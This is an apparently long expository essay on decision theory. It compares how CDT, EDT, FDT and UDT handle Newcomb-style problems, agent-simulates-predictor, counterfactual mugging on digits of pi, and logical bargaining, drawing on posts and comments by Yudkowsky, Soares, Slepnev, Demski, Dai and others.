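We can test FDT's verdict by comparing an agent who always takes one box with an agent who takes both only when the numbers match. The table leaves out the predictor's rare mistakes.

| Lottery number | Always take one box | Take both only on a match |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | No match: $3,000,000 | Match: $2,001,000; no match: $3,000,000 |
| Prime | Match or no match: $1,000,000 | No match: $1,000,000 |

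The predictor has to show the constant one-boxer a prime, so she never sees a match when the lottery number is composite. She collects from both the bank and the lottery. An agent who two-boxes on a match can see one then, because the predictor can copy the lottery's number and correctly expect her to take both boxes. She wins the lottery, as she would have anyway, but gets a thousand dollars instead of the bank's million. When the lottery number is prime, the predictor has to show her a different prime, and she earns the same as the constant one-boxer. So two-boxing on a match costs her $999,000 every time she does it.

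In *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*, Soares supposes that the predictor makes the numbers match whenever it can. If the lottery number is composite half the time, a CDT agent averages $1,001,000, an EDT agent $1,500,500 and an FDT agent $2,000,000. The EDT agent loses less if matches are rarer, averaging about $1,950,000 if the predictor produces only a tenth of the matches it could.

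A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked how two-boxing could be a mistake when 99.9 per cent of the two-boxers who see a match leave with $2 million, and 99.9 per cent of the one-boxers with only $1 million. The figures are right, but an agent's policy affects which days have a match. Suppose there are 1,000 days, the lottery number is composite on 500 of them, and the predictor matches the numbers whenever it can. The constant one-boxer sees a match on the 500 days when the lottery number is prime, and the agent who two-boxes on seeing a match sees one on the 500 days when it is composite. An agent's policy therefore determines whether a match means that she has won the lottery, but the lottery pays out on the same 500 days under either policy.

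The same thing happens with a pair of coins. Suppose someone tosses two coins in separate rooms, looks at both, and tells you that they match. If you see heads in one room, you can infer heads in the other. But if you turn that coin over, the other stays as it is, and the two no longer match. The report that they matched depended on how both coins landed, and it would have been different if either one alone had landed the other way.

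Yudkowsky and Soares suggest another way to tell a predictor from a lesion: ask what a CDT agent would bind herself to do in advance. She would gladly bind herself, before the predictor made its forecast, to take one box. She would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, since that would not protect her from the lesion. By this test, the number in the box is like the prediction and the lottery is like the lesion. A CDT agent who could bind herself early enough would commit to taking one box even on a match.

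(As it happens, 1033 is prime. Anyone who faces exactly this display and takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 and has met one of the predictor's rare mistakes.)

### Whether the story is consistent

Some readers thought that no predictor could do what the story requires, but a predictor can be correct even about an agent who takes both boxes only when its number matches the lottery number. It must show a prime if she will take one box and a composite number if she will take both. Suppose the lottery number is prime. If the predictor shows the same prime, she takes both boxes and the prediction is wrong. If it shows a composite number, the numbers differ, so she takes one box and the prediction is wrong again. If it shows a different prime, she takes one box and the prediction is correct.

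To defeat the predictor outright, the agent would have to take both boxes when its number is prime and one box when it is composite. She would need to know whether the number is prime, and the trolley keeps her from finding out.

The objection does point to one mistake. Yudkowsky stipulated that the predictor chooses its number independently of the lottery's, but against this agent the predictor has to avoid the lottery's number whenever that number is prime. A commenter proposed stipulating instead that the lottery draws its number independently of the predictor's, which is enough for the one-boxing argument.

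Others complained that the story does not specify which number the predictor shows when several would make the prediction correct. One commenter argued that an EDT agent cannot calculate her expected utilities without knowing this. Soares replied that her answer is the same however the predictor chooses, because once she sees a match, taking both boxes is strong evidence that the number is composite. He conceded that the theories can tie in some edge cases. For example, if the predictor never matches a composite number, the EDT agent never sees a match, always takes one box, and earns as much as the FDT agent.

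### Playing only when the numbers match

*The Interrupted Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* changes the story so that the agent may have good reason to take both boxes. On her way to the boxes, she passes a sign announcing an independent scenario. The predictor says it will not use her reasoning here to predict her in any other problem. The post suggests that she can then treat herself as having appeared in the middle of the game, with both numbers already in front of her, and take both boxes.

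The predictor's assurance does not justify this by itself. A commenter imagined an agent who receives the same assurance in a transparent-box problem where the predictor fills the large box only if she would leave the thousand dollars behind in every case. She finds the large box empty and takes the thousand, thinking this can't hurt anyone. But the box is empty because the predictor foresaw that she would take the money. The assurance covers only her other games, so it does not change this prediction.

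The post's author then stated the change explicitly: the game takes place only when the predictor can show the lottery's own number and still be right about the agent. A one-boxer therefore plays only when the lottery number is prime, and wins $1,000,000, while a two-boxer plays only when it is composite, and wins $2,001,000. If prime and composite days are equally common and an agent gets nothing when there is no game, one-boxing earns an average of $500,000 a day and two-boxing $1,000,500. Two-boxing is better whenever the lottery number has more than about a one-in-three chance of being composite.

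She still has no influence over the lottery number. A commenter explained that two-boxing works here because it makes her more likely to be playing when the number is composite. An FDT agent can accept this reasoning, since whether she gets to play depends on the prediction, which depends on her procedure.

If the lottery paid her even on days without a game, restricting the game to matching numbers would not by itself change the answer. One-boxing would then be worth $1,500,000 on average, because she would collect $2 million from the lottery on composite days and $1 million from the bank on prime days. Two-boxing would still be worth $1,000,500. Two-boxing is better in the interrupted game because she can collect the lottery prize only if the predictor lets her play.

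The agent has an even stronger reason to take both boxes if the predictor waits for a suitable day and only that day's payments count. Every agent then eventually plays, one-boxers with a prime number and two-boxers with a composite number. A commenter on Soares's analysis remarked that the agent could then act as though her choice affected the lottery's number, even though the lottery draws it at random.

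### Choosing alike

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other player does, so CDT recommends it. But if the other player is a psychological twin who reasons the same way, FDT recommends cooperating, because the same function produces both choices. Soares observes in *notes on can you control the past* that the players need to share only a decision algorithm, which is much smaller than a whole mind.

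Suppose a truthful predictor tells the agent that she and the other player, X, make the same choice, and she knows nothing else about X. In the discussion of *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Yudkowsky argued that this isn't necessarily a reason to cooperate, because X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. The predictor could have simulated the agent, seen her defect, and noticed that her choice matched the paper, which would still have read "Defect" if she had cooperated.

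Yudkowsky relied here on the principle behind his repair for the pi case: an agent controls a fact only if its correlation with her decision arises without anyone having already computed that decision. A correlation between two programs meets this condition if someone can examine them and show that they must give the same output, without knowing what it is, but not if someone runs both and compares the results. The agent still controls the contents of Newcomb's box, although the predictor has computed her decision, because the contents are a consequence of that computation. The writing on the paper and the lottery's number are not consequences of it, so she does not control them. Yudkowsky admitted that the rule looked somewhat ad hoc, but thought it a point in the rule's favour that it also handled agent X.

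Several commenters thought she should cooperate anyway. One argued that the predictor's statement rules out the two outcomes in which the players choose differently, so she can only choose between both cooperating and both defecting, and it doesn't matter why their choices agree. Another argued that cooperating wins if X is correlated with her and loses her nothing otherwise. If X is a piece of paper reading "Defect" and she would cooperate on hearing the statement, the statement would be false and the predictor would never make it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's side compared the case to hearing that your answer will be the same as a certain digit of pi, which would not let you choose the digit.

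The predictor's reasons for speaking matter here, as they do in the interrupted game. Suppose the predictor tells the agent "you and X choose alike" only when this would be true, and suppose she defects if it tells her nothing. If X is her twin, X hears whatever she hears.

| What X is | Cooperate when told | Defect when told |
|---|---|---|
| Paper reading "Defect" | not told: $1,000 | told: $1,000 |
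| Paper reading "Cooperate" | not guaranteed by any effect on the paper, but told: $1,000,000 | not told: $1,001,000 |
| A twin | told: $1,000,000 | told: $1,000 |

Cooperating when told of the correlation gains $999,000 against a twin, costs $1,000 against a cooperative paper and makes no difference against a paper reading "Defect", so it is the better policy unless cooperative papers are more than about a thousand times as common as twins. The commenters are right about an agent who doesn't know what X is, although she never affects what is written on a paper. If she knows that X is a paper reading "Defect", she has nothing to gain by cooperating, and she could lose $1,000 if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes.

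Yudkowsky's principle gives a less comfortable answer when two programs match. In *Lucky Omega Problem*, a programmer submits a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma on the programmer's behalf, against an opponent drawn at random from all programs up to a certain length. The submitted program learns whether the opponent's code is identical to its own. The opponent is always told "yes", true or not. The programmer submits a general-purpose agent and, despite the enormous odds against a match, that agent is told "yes".

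Nobody had to run either program to discover the match, so by Yudkowsky's principle the agent's decision does control the opponent's. FDT also recommends cooperating, because both programs compute the same function. But the programmer would have done better to submit a program that always defects. The choice of program does not influence the draw. If the draw produces the cooperating agent, a program that always defects gets the highest possible payoff against it. Against any other opponent, the two programs do equally well, provided that the agent defects when it receives a "no". UDT therefore recommends defecting even after a "yes". One commenter traced the disagreement to whether the agent should use the probabilities it has after learning of the match or those the programmer had before the draw, and doubted that any deeper fact settled the question.

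## What if the agent can compute the prediction itself?

In the pi case, the agent cannot work out the mathematical fact because the digit is too remote, and in the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem, an approaching trolley leaves her no time. In April 2010, Drescher proposed a problem in which the agent can work out the fact, which is the prediction itself. Slepnev wrote it up the next year in *Example decision theory problem*, calling it "agent simulates predictor". Drescher credits Wei Dai and others with earlier Prisoner's Dilemma cases that raise the same difficulty.

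In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has far less computing power than the agent, so it cannot simulate her. It relies instead on a general understanding of how her program makes decisions and how much she can compute. She knows the predictor's program and has enough computing power to run it to completion.

Suppose she uses UDT. She runs the predictor's program and learns what it predicted. She now gives that prediction a probability of 1 whichever option she considers, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The predictor can work this out without knowing what her simulation will show, so it predicts that she will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. Her simulation correctly shows that the box is empty, and she leaves with $1,000. A much weaker agent who predictably took one box would have left with $1 million.

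UDT's failure here is surprising, since a UDT agent takes only the large box even when she can see a million dollars in it. She does this because she chooses a policy without using her input. But she does use whatever mathematics she can work out while comparing policies. The output of a known program is mathematics, so she takes into account what she calculates about the box's contents.

### Stronger axioms against longer proofs

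The story seems to need a predictor that is weaker than the agent but still predicts her reliably. Slepnev showed how this is possible by separating two ways a reasoner can be strong. It can have stronger axioms, which let it prove more, or it can search through longer proofs.

In one model of this kind, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and the predictor reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is much stronger. It can prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true, while Peano arithmetic cannot prove even that ZFC is consistent.

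The predictor searches for a ZFC proof, up to a fixed length, that the agent takes one box or that she takes both. It fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that she takes one box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent can find out whether Peano arithmetic proves a statement, however long the proof. She looks for a proof that some option yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first option for which she finds a proof.

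1. The predictor's search is long but finite, so Peano arithmetic can check every step of it. Whatever the predictor does, the agent has a proof that it does so.
2. Suppose the predictor fills the box. Then she has a proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. This is the first payoff she looks for, and one-boxing has no such proof, so she takes both boxes.
3. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty. Then she has a proof that two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing nothing, and no proof of anything better. She again takes both boxes.
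4. So she takes both boxes whatever the predictor does. This argument is short, and ZFC can carry it out, because it can prove that Peano arithmetic will not mislead her about the payoffs. The predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty.

The agent loses the million in steps 2 and 3, where she takes the result of the predictor's search as given and compares only what each option adds. She is right about what the box contains. But because she makes the same choice whichever result she starts from, the predictor can prove what she will do without finishing her calculation. If her program took one box whatever the search showed, the predictor could prove that just as easily and would fill the box.

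Her formal system, Peano arithmetic, also treats the option she rejects oddly. It proves that one-boxing yields nothing but does not prove that it yields a million. If she one-boxes, then ZFC has proved a falsehood, because she can check that the predictor found a proof in ZFC that she two-boxes. Peano arithmetic cannot rule this out, so it cannot refute the assumption that she one-boxes, and under that assumption the box is empty. If she could establish that ZFC proves only truths, she could also prove that she does not one-box. Her system would then prove that one-boxing yields a million, or any other sum, by the kind of spurious proof that troubled the agent choosing between the 5 and the 10. The conditional "if she one-boxes, she gets nothing" looks legitimate because she cannot establish that the predictor's axioms are sound.

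The result changes if the agent and the predictor swap strengths, so that the agent searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length and the predictor searches Peano arithmetic proofs for as long as it needs. Her program now finishes in a limited time, so Peano arithmetic can prove what it does at each step, and the predictor will find a proof of whatever she does. She cannot run the predictor's search, but she can prove that it will be right, because ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is sound. She therefore proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, finds no proof that anything yields more, and takes one box.

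| | Agent | Predictor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent simulates predictor | Weaker axioms, longer proofs | Stronger axioms, shorter proofs | Two-boxes, gets $1,000 |
| Agent trusts predictor | Stronger axioms, shorter proofs | Weaker axioms, longer proofs | One-boxes, gets $1,000,000 |

The same two outcomes occur without limits on proof length. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gives both parties oracles that search proofs of every length. One party has the stronger axioms, those of ZFC. The other has the greater power to compute, and its axioms are Peano arithmetic together with every true statement of the form "all numbers have this property", where a finite computation can check the property for any single number.

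### Whether two-boxing is a mistake

An agent who knows that the box is empty, and that nothing will fill it, has an obvious reason to take the thousand. One critic of the problem said that the predictor was really a rock, stipulated to read "two-boxes", and that no choice of hers would change the writing. Drescher agreed that the prediction does not depend on her choice in UDT's sense of "depend". But he asked whether that is the right sense for making decisions, and did not think that UDT's own verdict could settle the matter. The critic replied that the arguments for UDT's notion of dependence might be good enough to cover this case too, and that a dispute about the answer does not discredit them.

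The comparison with a rock ignores why the predictor wrote what it did. A piece of paper that reads "Defect" would read the same whatever agent it faced, but the predictor wrote "two-boxes" because it examined the agent's program and found that she would simulate the predictor and then take both boxes. Someone writing a program for this problem would not write hers. That doesn't show that she should take one box once she is running. A causal decision theorist will say that she merely has the wrong program for this problem, as the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem has the wrong disposition.

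Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's that raises the same problem without any boxes. A human and a UDT agent that can simulate her completely each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither receives anything. The human has only heard that UDT is a powerful predictor, and reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1. She writes 9, and the agent writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor loses to the "dumber" player.

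The human writes 9 because she expects the agent to adapt to whatever it foresees, so she can safely demand nearly everything. She would not have written 9 if she had expected the agent to write 5 regardless. The critic again answers that the agent faces a rock, this time with a 9 on it, and does well to get a dollar. That would be true if the number, like one on a rock, did not depend on how the agent was expected to respond.

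Using the inference is much easier to defend when the agent really cannot affect the forecast. Suppose the game has many rounds, and the predictor always forecasts that the agent will repeat her choice from the previous round. Taking one box costs her $1,000 now and puts a million dollars in the next round's box, so it is worth doing if she values a dollar in the next round at more than a tenth of a cent today. In the last round she should take both boxes. The forecast for that round depends only on what she has already done, so she loses nothing by computing it first.

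This defence does not apply if the predictor understands her program. The predictor can then foresee that she will take both boxes in the last round, or in any round if she cares very little about the future, and leave the box empty in that round. She would have earned more in that round if she were predictably going to take one box, so her impatience does not explain why two-boxing should be best for her.

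She may also be an agent who cannot be foreseen to take one box. If she would do so only at the end of a calculation too long for the predictor to follow, it will find no proof and leave the box empty. Once she has thought for that long, the million is gone whichever option she takes, and the best she can do is collect the thousand. (She could also use her greater power to find out the forecast and do the opposite. But a predictor that finds no proof leaves the box empty, so defying it this way earns her nothing.)

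### Committing before the simulation is complete

If the trouble is that the agent thinks too long, she could decide sooner. In an approach from 2016, she commits to one-boxing before she finishes simulating the predictor. The predictor can then follow her reasoning up to the commitment and prove that she will take one box no matter what she computes afterwards.

Drescher tested this approach by changing the rules. The agent must output a full simulation of the predictor before she says "one box" or "two boxes", and she gets nothing if she fails. Each of her possible outputs is a candidate simulation followed by a choice. To prove that any output is worth more than nothing, she must prove that its simulation is correct. Drescher asked when she could commit if every output looked worthless until then.

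The reply was that she could treat her output as separate pieces and choose a box before the simulation. She would need a rule of thumb for how to divide her outputs and how much computing to spend on each division. She might also have to prove, while choosing the box, that she would later produce the correct simulation, and an agent who reasons by proof has trouble proving such things about herself. She could perhaps hand the simulation to a simpler subroutine that she can prove things about.

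Drescher's other variant is harder. The rules of the game are encrypted, and the complete simulation of the predictor is the key. At first, the agent knows only that decryption will reveal the rules, so she cannot commit to one-boxing in advance. By the time she learns that there are boxes, she has already simulated the predictor. The proponent of the 2016 approach suggested that she use the simulation to decrypt the rules but set it aside when she reasons about the predictor. Drescher asked on what principle she would set aside inferences she had already made, and the proponent had no good answer.

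Even in the original problem, an agent who reasons by proof has trouble knowing when to stop. If she plans to stop well before the predictor's time runs out, she can reason that taking one box will mean there is a short proof that she does, and that the predictor will find it. She doesn't need to know that the predictor's axioms are sound, only that it will find that proof. But an agent who always stops early will do badly in problems that reward longer thought.

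In the discussion of *Predictable Exploration* (2017), Demski considers whether the agent could recognise the right moment to stop thinking. That moment would have to be early enough for the agent to prove that the predictor could still foresee the agent's choice, and late enough for the agent to check that the predictor will make no false predictions in its limited time. Without that check, the agent could not rule out getting the money from both boxes by thinking for longer. Demski thinks it very unlikely that any one moment meets both conditions, because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

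### Learning to trust a stronger predictor

The proof-based agent can establish the predictor's reliability only by proof. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, let alone that everything proved by a system with additional axioms is true. So an agent with weaker axioms than the predictor's cannot trust it in advance and has to check its run, by which point she knows the prediction.

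A reasoner that works with probabilities can gain confidence in other ways. If a stronger system has been right about many statements that the reasoner later checked, the reasoner can come to expect the next one to be right too. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle from Löb's theorem does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. They sketch results on when such agents, including several versions of UDT, will trust their later selves enough to keep their properties over time.

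Demski points out in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) that a logical inductor with enough computing time learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems, so computing time and proof strength are no longer separate advantages. In Demski's version of the problem, the agent and the predictor therefore differ only in how long they run their inductors. Demski also expects a logical inductor to have a period when it already trusts the predictor but does not yet know the prediction, which the proof-based agent lacks.

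Demski proposes choosing the policy in that window. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses its probabilities to pick a policy. She then runs it for much longer, and the policy determines how she uses what she learns. At the early stage she does not know the prediction, so her choice of policy is still evidence about it. The predictor runs for longer than this early stage, though not as long as the full agent, so it can work out which policy she picked and respond to it. One-boxing therefore looks better to her, and she sticks to it after running the simulation.

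The best policy depends on how the predictor acts on its forecast. If it fills the box whenever it is at least 95 per cent confident that she will take one box, she can randomise so that she takes both boxes just under 5 per cent of the time. On average, this earns her almost $50 more than the million. If the predictor puts in money in proportion to its confidence, she should take one box every time.

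An agent who trusts the predictor may still take both boxes if she loses that trust when she imagines doing so. A critic of the 2016 approach raised this possibility for an agent who thinks the predictor's stronger axioms are probably consistent. She expects to take one box, and expects the predictor to have proved that she will. If she then supposes that she takes both, she may infer that the predictor proved a falsehood, that its axioms are inconsistent, and that the box is full. Taking both would then seem to pay $1,001,000. The proponent had no proof that the approach avoids this problem, and came to consider it a more serious flaw than it had first appeared. The approach might give sensible results only for an agent who does not trust herself much, which would be a severe handicap in any plan with several steps.

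An agent that chooses its policy early can learn what two-boxing would earn. In Garrabrant's example with the 5 and the 10, random trials misled the agent because the predictor could not foresee them. *Predictable Exploration* has the agent occasionally try out whole policies, chosen in a way that looks random to the inductor after a brief run but is predictable to anyone who computes for longer. When the agent tries the policy of taking both boxes, the predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent then observes that the policy pays $1,000 and doesn't have to guess what a predictor would have done if its axioms had failed.

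## Should an agent ignore a mathematical fact it has already worked out?

An agent who commits to one-boxing before she finishes simulating the predictor gets a million dollars. Ignoring what she later learns benefits her in her actual situation. Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* contrasts such cases with others where the benefit goes only to a version of the agent that she now knows does not exist. If what she has learned is a mathematical fact, that version could not have existed.

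### Paying after the coin has landed

The standard case comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays her $10,000 only if it predicts she would have paid on tails. The predictor is honest and never wrong. She first hears of the game when the predictor tells her the coin has landed tails and asks for the money, and she will never meet the predictor again.

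Before the toss, an agent who would pay could expect 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and one who would refuse could expect nothing. Nearly everyone agrees that she should bind herself to pay if she can do so in advance, but in Nesov's problem she gets no such chance. Once she knows about the coin, paying only costs her $100. CDT recommends refusing, and so does EDT, because an agent who has seen tails is certain that she won't get the $10,000 whatever she does. In 2009 Yudkowsky listed the case among the problems he could not solve with TDT. UDT recommends paying, since that was the better policy before the toss.

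Some commenters argued for paying by reversing the story. Suppose the predictor had said, "The coin landed heads, and I would have given you $10,000, but I saw that you would have refused to pay on tails." The agent would wish she were someone who pays. Another commenter imagined that, while you are out, a friend spends $100 on your behalf to buy one of the last two tickets in a draw for $10,000. The ticket loses, and the friend wants the $100 back. Most people would repay the friend, though they also have a friendship to protect, and nobody has a friendship with the predictor.

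One commenter imagined a different predictor, which asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the mugger. If the agent expects to meet this predictor with probability *p* and the mugger otherwise, a policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000*p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about one third. UDT uses the value of *p* from before the agent met either of them, so the mugger's arrival does not change the recommendation.

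### A digit of pi in place of the coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov 2009), the predictor's offer depends on whether the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even or odd. The predictor tells the agent that the digit is 8, which is even, and asks her for $100. If the digit had been odd, it would have given her $10,000, provided that she would pay if the digit were even. Suppose she has time to calculate the digit before she answers, and confirms that it is 8.

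In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) and in a discussion with Dai, Slepnev argues that she should still pay.

1. A good decision theory recommends whatever the agent would have committed herself to doing.
2. Making a commitment is like writing a program that will choose on your behalf. So imagine an AI that has to write a program to face the mugging. The AI cannot compute the digit, but the program will be able to, and the AI keeps the winnings.
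3. The AI has only one thing to decide, which is whether the program pays if asked.
4. Deciding that it pays is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
5. An AI that finds odd and even equally likely should accept the bet. So the program should pay, even when it holds a proof that the digit is even.

A commenter objected to step 3, because the program could compute the digit and act on the answer. Another replied that computing the digit adds nothing, since the mugger asks for money only if the digit is even, so the request already reveals that it is even. Slepnev at first thought the objection refuted the argument, then decided it did not.

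If the argument works, an agent needs a permanent "logical prior", a set of starting probabilities for mathematical statements that she keeps using however much mathematics she learns. Slepnev found this startling. The agent would have to keep accepting bargains that help copies of herself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, even after working out that 2 + 2 = 4.

### Paperclips and staples

*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012) raises the stakes and replaces the mugger with a trading partner. In its scenario, you want only to maximise the number of paperclips. A predictor has computed the millionth digit of pi and used it to decide what the universe can produce and whether to put you or a staple-maker in charge.

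| Millionth digit | Who has control | If they keep it | If they hand it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | You | 10^10 paperclips | 10^20 staples |
| Even | The staple-maker | 10^10 staples | 10^20 paperclips |

You calculate the digit and confirm that it is odd. The staple-maker now asks you for control of the universe. It says that before you knew the digit, you would have wanted a deal in which whoever got control gave it to the other. The deal offered you an even chance of 10^20 paperclips, while refusing offered an even chance of only 10^10, so the deal gave you ten billion times as many paperclips in expectation. But if you honour it now, you will get no paperclips.

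One commenter argued that you should keep control, using a principle that normally favours paying. On this view, UDT coordinates agents in different situations by having them all choose on the basis of what they have in common. Two agents who see a coin land differently do not share the result, so they have to ignore it. But mathematics is the same for everyone, so you and the staple-maker can both use the digit, and a plan that uses it gives you the universe.

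The reply was to suppose that you hear about the game before you can compute the digit, and that you may replace yourself with an agent who will hand over control. You would surely do so, since this gives you an even chance of 10^20 paperclips. The commenter then noticed that, oddly, if you keep control, learning the digit makes the problem worth less to you whatever the digit is. If you learn that you are in charge, you can get at most 10^10 paperclips, and if you learn that you are not, you have nothing to trade for the 10^20. The commenter switched sides, switched back, and ended up unsure how to make such decisions.

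Dai did not settle the matter either. If the staple-maker is right, you should honour deals you would have made if you hadn't known some of the facts you now know, and it is unclear which facts you should disregard. You might have made a different deal if you hadn't known that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. Dai also had a practical case in mind, in which two people are building an AI together and disagree about its goals. They could agree on a compromise now, or have the AI work one out later, when it knows how efficiently it can achieve each person's goals and the person with the weaker position has less to offer.

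### Caring only about the actual world

The simplest objection to paying is that the digit could not have been odd, so nobody could have collected the $10,000. Some people also say they care only about the actual world.

The digit could not have been odd, but this distinguishes it from the coin less than it first seems to. Nesov stipulated that the coin is deterministic, so given the past and the laws of nature, it could only have landed tails. The two cases do differ, because a world where the coin lands heads is consistent with everything the agent knew before the toss, while a world where the digit is odd contains a contradiction. But she could not have found that contradiction without doing the calculation, and until then she was as ignorant of the digit as of the coin.

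Caring only about the actual world doesn't settle the question either. Before she calculates, someone with this attitude still wants to be a person who pays, because the actual digit might be odd, in which case she could get the $10,000. To justify refusing afterward, she also has to hold that she should judge the payment by what she knows now, which is what the two sides disagree about. Defenders of paying also assume their side of this disagreement when they point out that payers do better on average, because the average includes an outcome that she has ruled out.

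One could try to avoid this by averaging over real games. About half of the digits of pi are odd, so if a predictor plays 1,000 games with randomly chosen digits, an agent who always pays ends up with about $4.95 million, all of it in the actual world. A commenter on Dai's problem replied that this is a different problem. Refusing is best for each particular digit that turns out to be even, and paying is right only to the extent that the agent can't treat this game separately from the others. The result also depends on how the predictor picks its digits. Commenters on *Two Types of Updatelessness* imagined a predictor that searches for complicated false statements and offers a reward if they are true. An agent who gives each statement even odds of being true and ignores how the predictor chose it will pay every time and never receive anything.

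Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, makes the cost of paying more vivid by repeating the game. The predictor comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have brought $10,000 every week instead. By the hundredth week the agent has handed over $10,000 and may well feel foolish. The feeling is stronger if the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Yet the calculation in favour of paying is the same each week, and UDT recommends paying for ever.

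Demski thinks the discomfort points to a real problem. When we apply UDT to a story like this, we assume that the agent's starting probabilities describe the story well. Real agents have to begin with much vaguer beliefs and learn what situation they are in. Suppose an agent initially gives a probability of one half to a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse muggers on Earth. Under UDT, she must refuse on Earth for the sake of the lizards' reward, even long after she has become certain that there are no lizards. Demski considers a rule under which she eventually takes each fact she has learned as given, and so stops paying at some point. But this rule gives her a reason to alter herself beforehand so that she never stops paying, and it doesn't specify when she should start taking a fact as given.

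### What the predictor has to simulate

All of this assumes that the predictor can tell what the agent would do if the digit were different. Nesov first wrote about the logical version in reply to a commenter who believed that an agent could do well whether the digit was even or odd by acting on her own calculation. She computes the digit whenever the predictor asks for money, and if it is even, she refuses and keeps her $100. If it is odd, the predictor has to simulate asking her, and the simulated agent computes the digit, finds that it is odd and pays. The predictor then gives the real agent $10,000.

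Nesov answered that the predictor should instead simulate what she would do if the digit were even, with her own calculation also coming out even. Suppose her program contains the instruction "if the digit is odd, give $100". Nesov's predictor finds the part that tests the digit, replaces its result with "not odd", and runs the rest. The altered program keeps the money, so the real agent gets nothing.

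The best rule depends on the kind of predictor she faces. The table shows the average winnings under each of three rules, assuming odd and even are equally likely.

| Rule when asked | Predictor runs her on the true mathematics | Predictor feeds her a false digit |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Compute the digit and pay only if it is odd | $5,000 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

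If the predictor leaves the agent's mathematics alone, she should use the digit. Step 3 of Slepnev's argument fails in this case because the program can be asked for money inside the simulation when the digit is odd, so the AI that writes it has more than one thing to decide. If the predictor falsifies her calculation, step 3 holds, and a program that always pays is best.

A commenter on Nesov's post thought that only one of these predictors has a well-defined task. Anyone can find out what an agent would do on being *told* that the digit is even by running her program with that message as input. But there is no objective answer to what she would do if the digit *were* even, because the result depends on which parts of her program the predictor changes. An agent who knew the predictor's methods could rewrite herself to produce the result it rewards, and would want to do so regardless of the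 decision theory she started with.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018), by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, illustrates the arbitrariness clearly with two agents whose logical inductors both know the true digit. In the first agent, most of the influential traders compute pi in obvious ways, and the predictor finds and falsifies their results. In the second, they use obscure methods that the predictor misses. When the predictor tries to simulate the second agent with a false digit, she still believes the true one, realises that the situation is not real, and pays because it costs her nothing. The predictor rewards only her, although both agents have the same beliefs about the digit. Diffractor calls the problem unfair for this reason, and concludes that it has more to do with controlling the predictor's computation than with caring about impossible worlds.

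One argument for paying the falsifying predictor does not require the agent to care about impossible worlds. A commenter observed that if the predictor can tamper with a simulated agent's calculation, an agent who calculates that the digit is even can't be sure she is right. She might be the real agent, in which case the digit is even, or a simulated one, in which case it is odd. If she finds these equally likely and wants the real agent to have the money, paying is worth $4,950 on average. She does not have to ignore a proof, because she has good reason to doubt that she has one. The argument is weaker if the predictor forecasts her choice without running anything that could share her doubts.

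Another way to make the predictor's question definite is to use proof lengths. In a comment on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Slepnev describes an agent that searches only short proofs and a predictor that searches medium ones, long enough to simulate the agent completely. Only a long proof can show whether the digit is odd or even. If the digit is odd, the predictor pays when it can prove "if the digit is even, the agent pays". The agent adds up what each choice yields in the two cases, and can easily prove that paying yields 10,000 − 100 = 9,900. Refusing would beat this only if the predictor could prove the conditional even though the agent refuses. But the predictor could also prove that the agent refuses, and the two results together would show that the digit is odd, which by assumption takes a longer proof, so the agent pays.

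Slepnev then noticed a serious flaw. We know that the digit is hard to compute, but an agent limited to short proofs can't prove this. She can't rule out that the predictor might find a medium-length proof that the digit is odd. The "if" clause of the conditional would then be false, and the predictor would reward everyone. She pays only because she can't work out what would follow from refusing. Demski replied that an agent who uses probabilities could learn from experience that such digits are hard to compute. That seems right, though she would still have to decide how much to calculate before choosing.

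The agent need not ignore everything she knows. Diffractor considers a mugging on one bit when the agent may first look at another. Suppose the first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it three times in four. The predictor pays her $2 if the second bit is 1, provided that she would pay $1 if it were 0. Always paying earns an average of 50 cents. If she looks at the first bit and pays only when it is 1, she earns an average of 62.5 cents, because she avoids the bet when it would lose money on average. This works only if the predictor keeps the first bit as it is when it imagines a different second bit. If it changes the first bit to 0 as well, the simulated agent always refuses, and the agent who looks loses an average of 12.5 cents. Diffractor infers that she should use every fact that stays the same in the predictor's imagined case, so she has reason to set aside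 only the facts the predictor changes.

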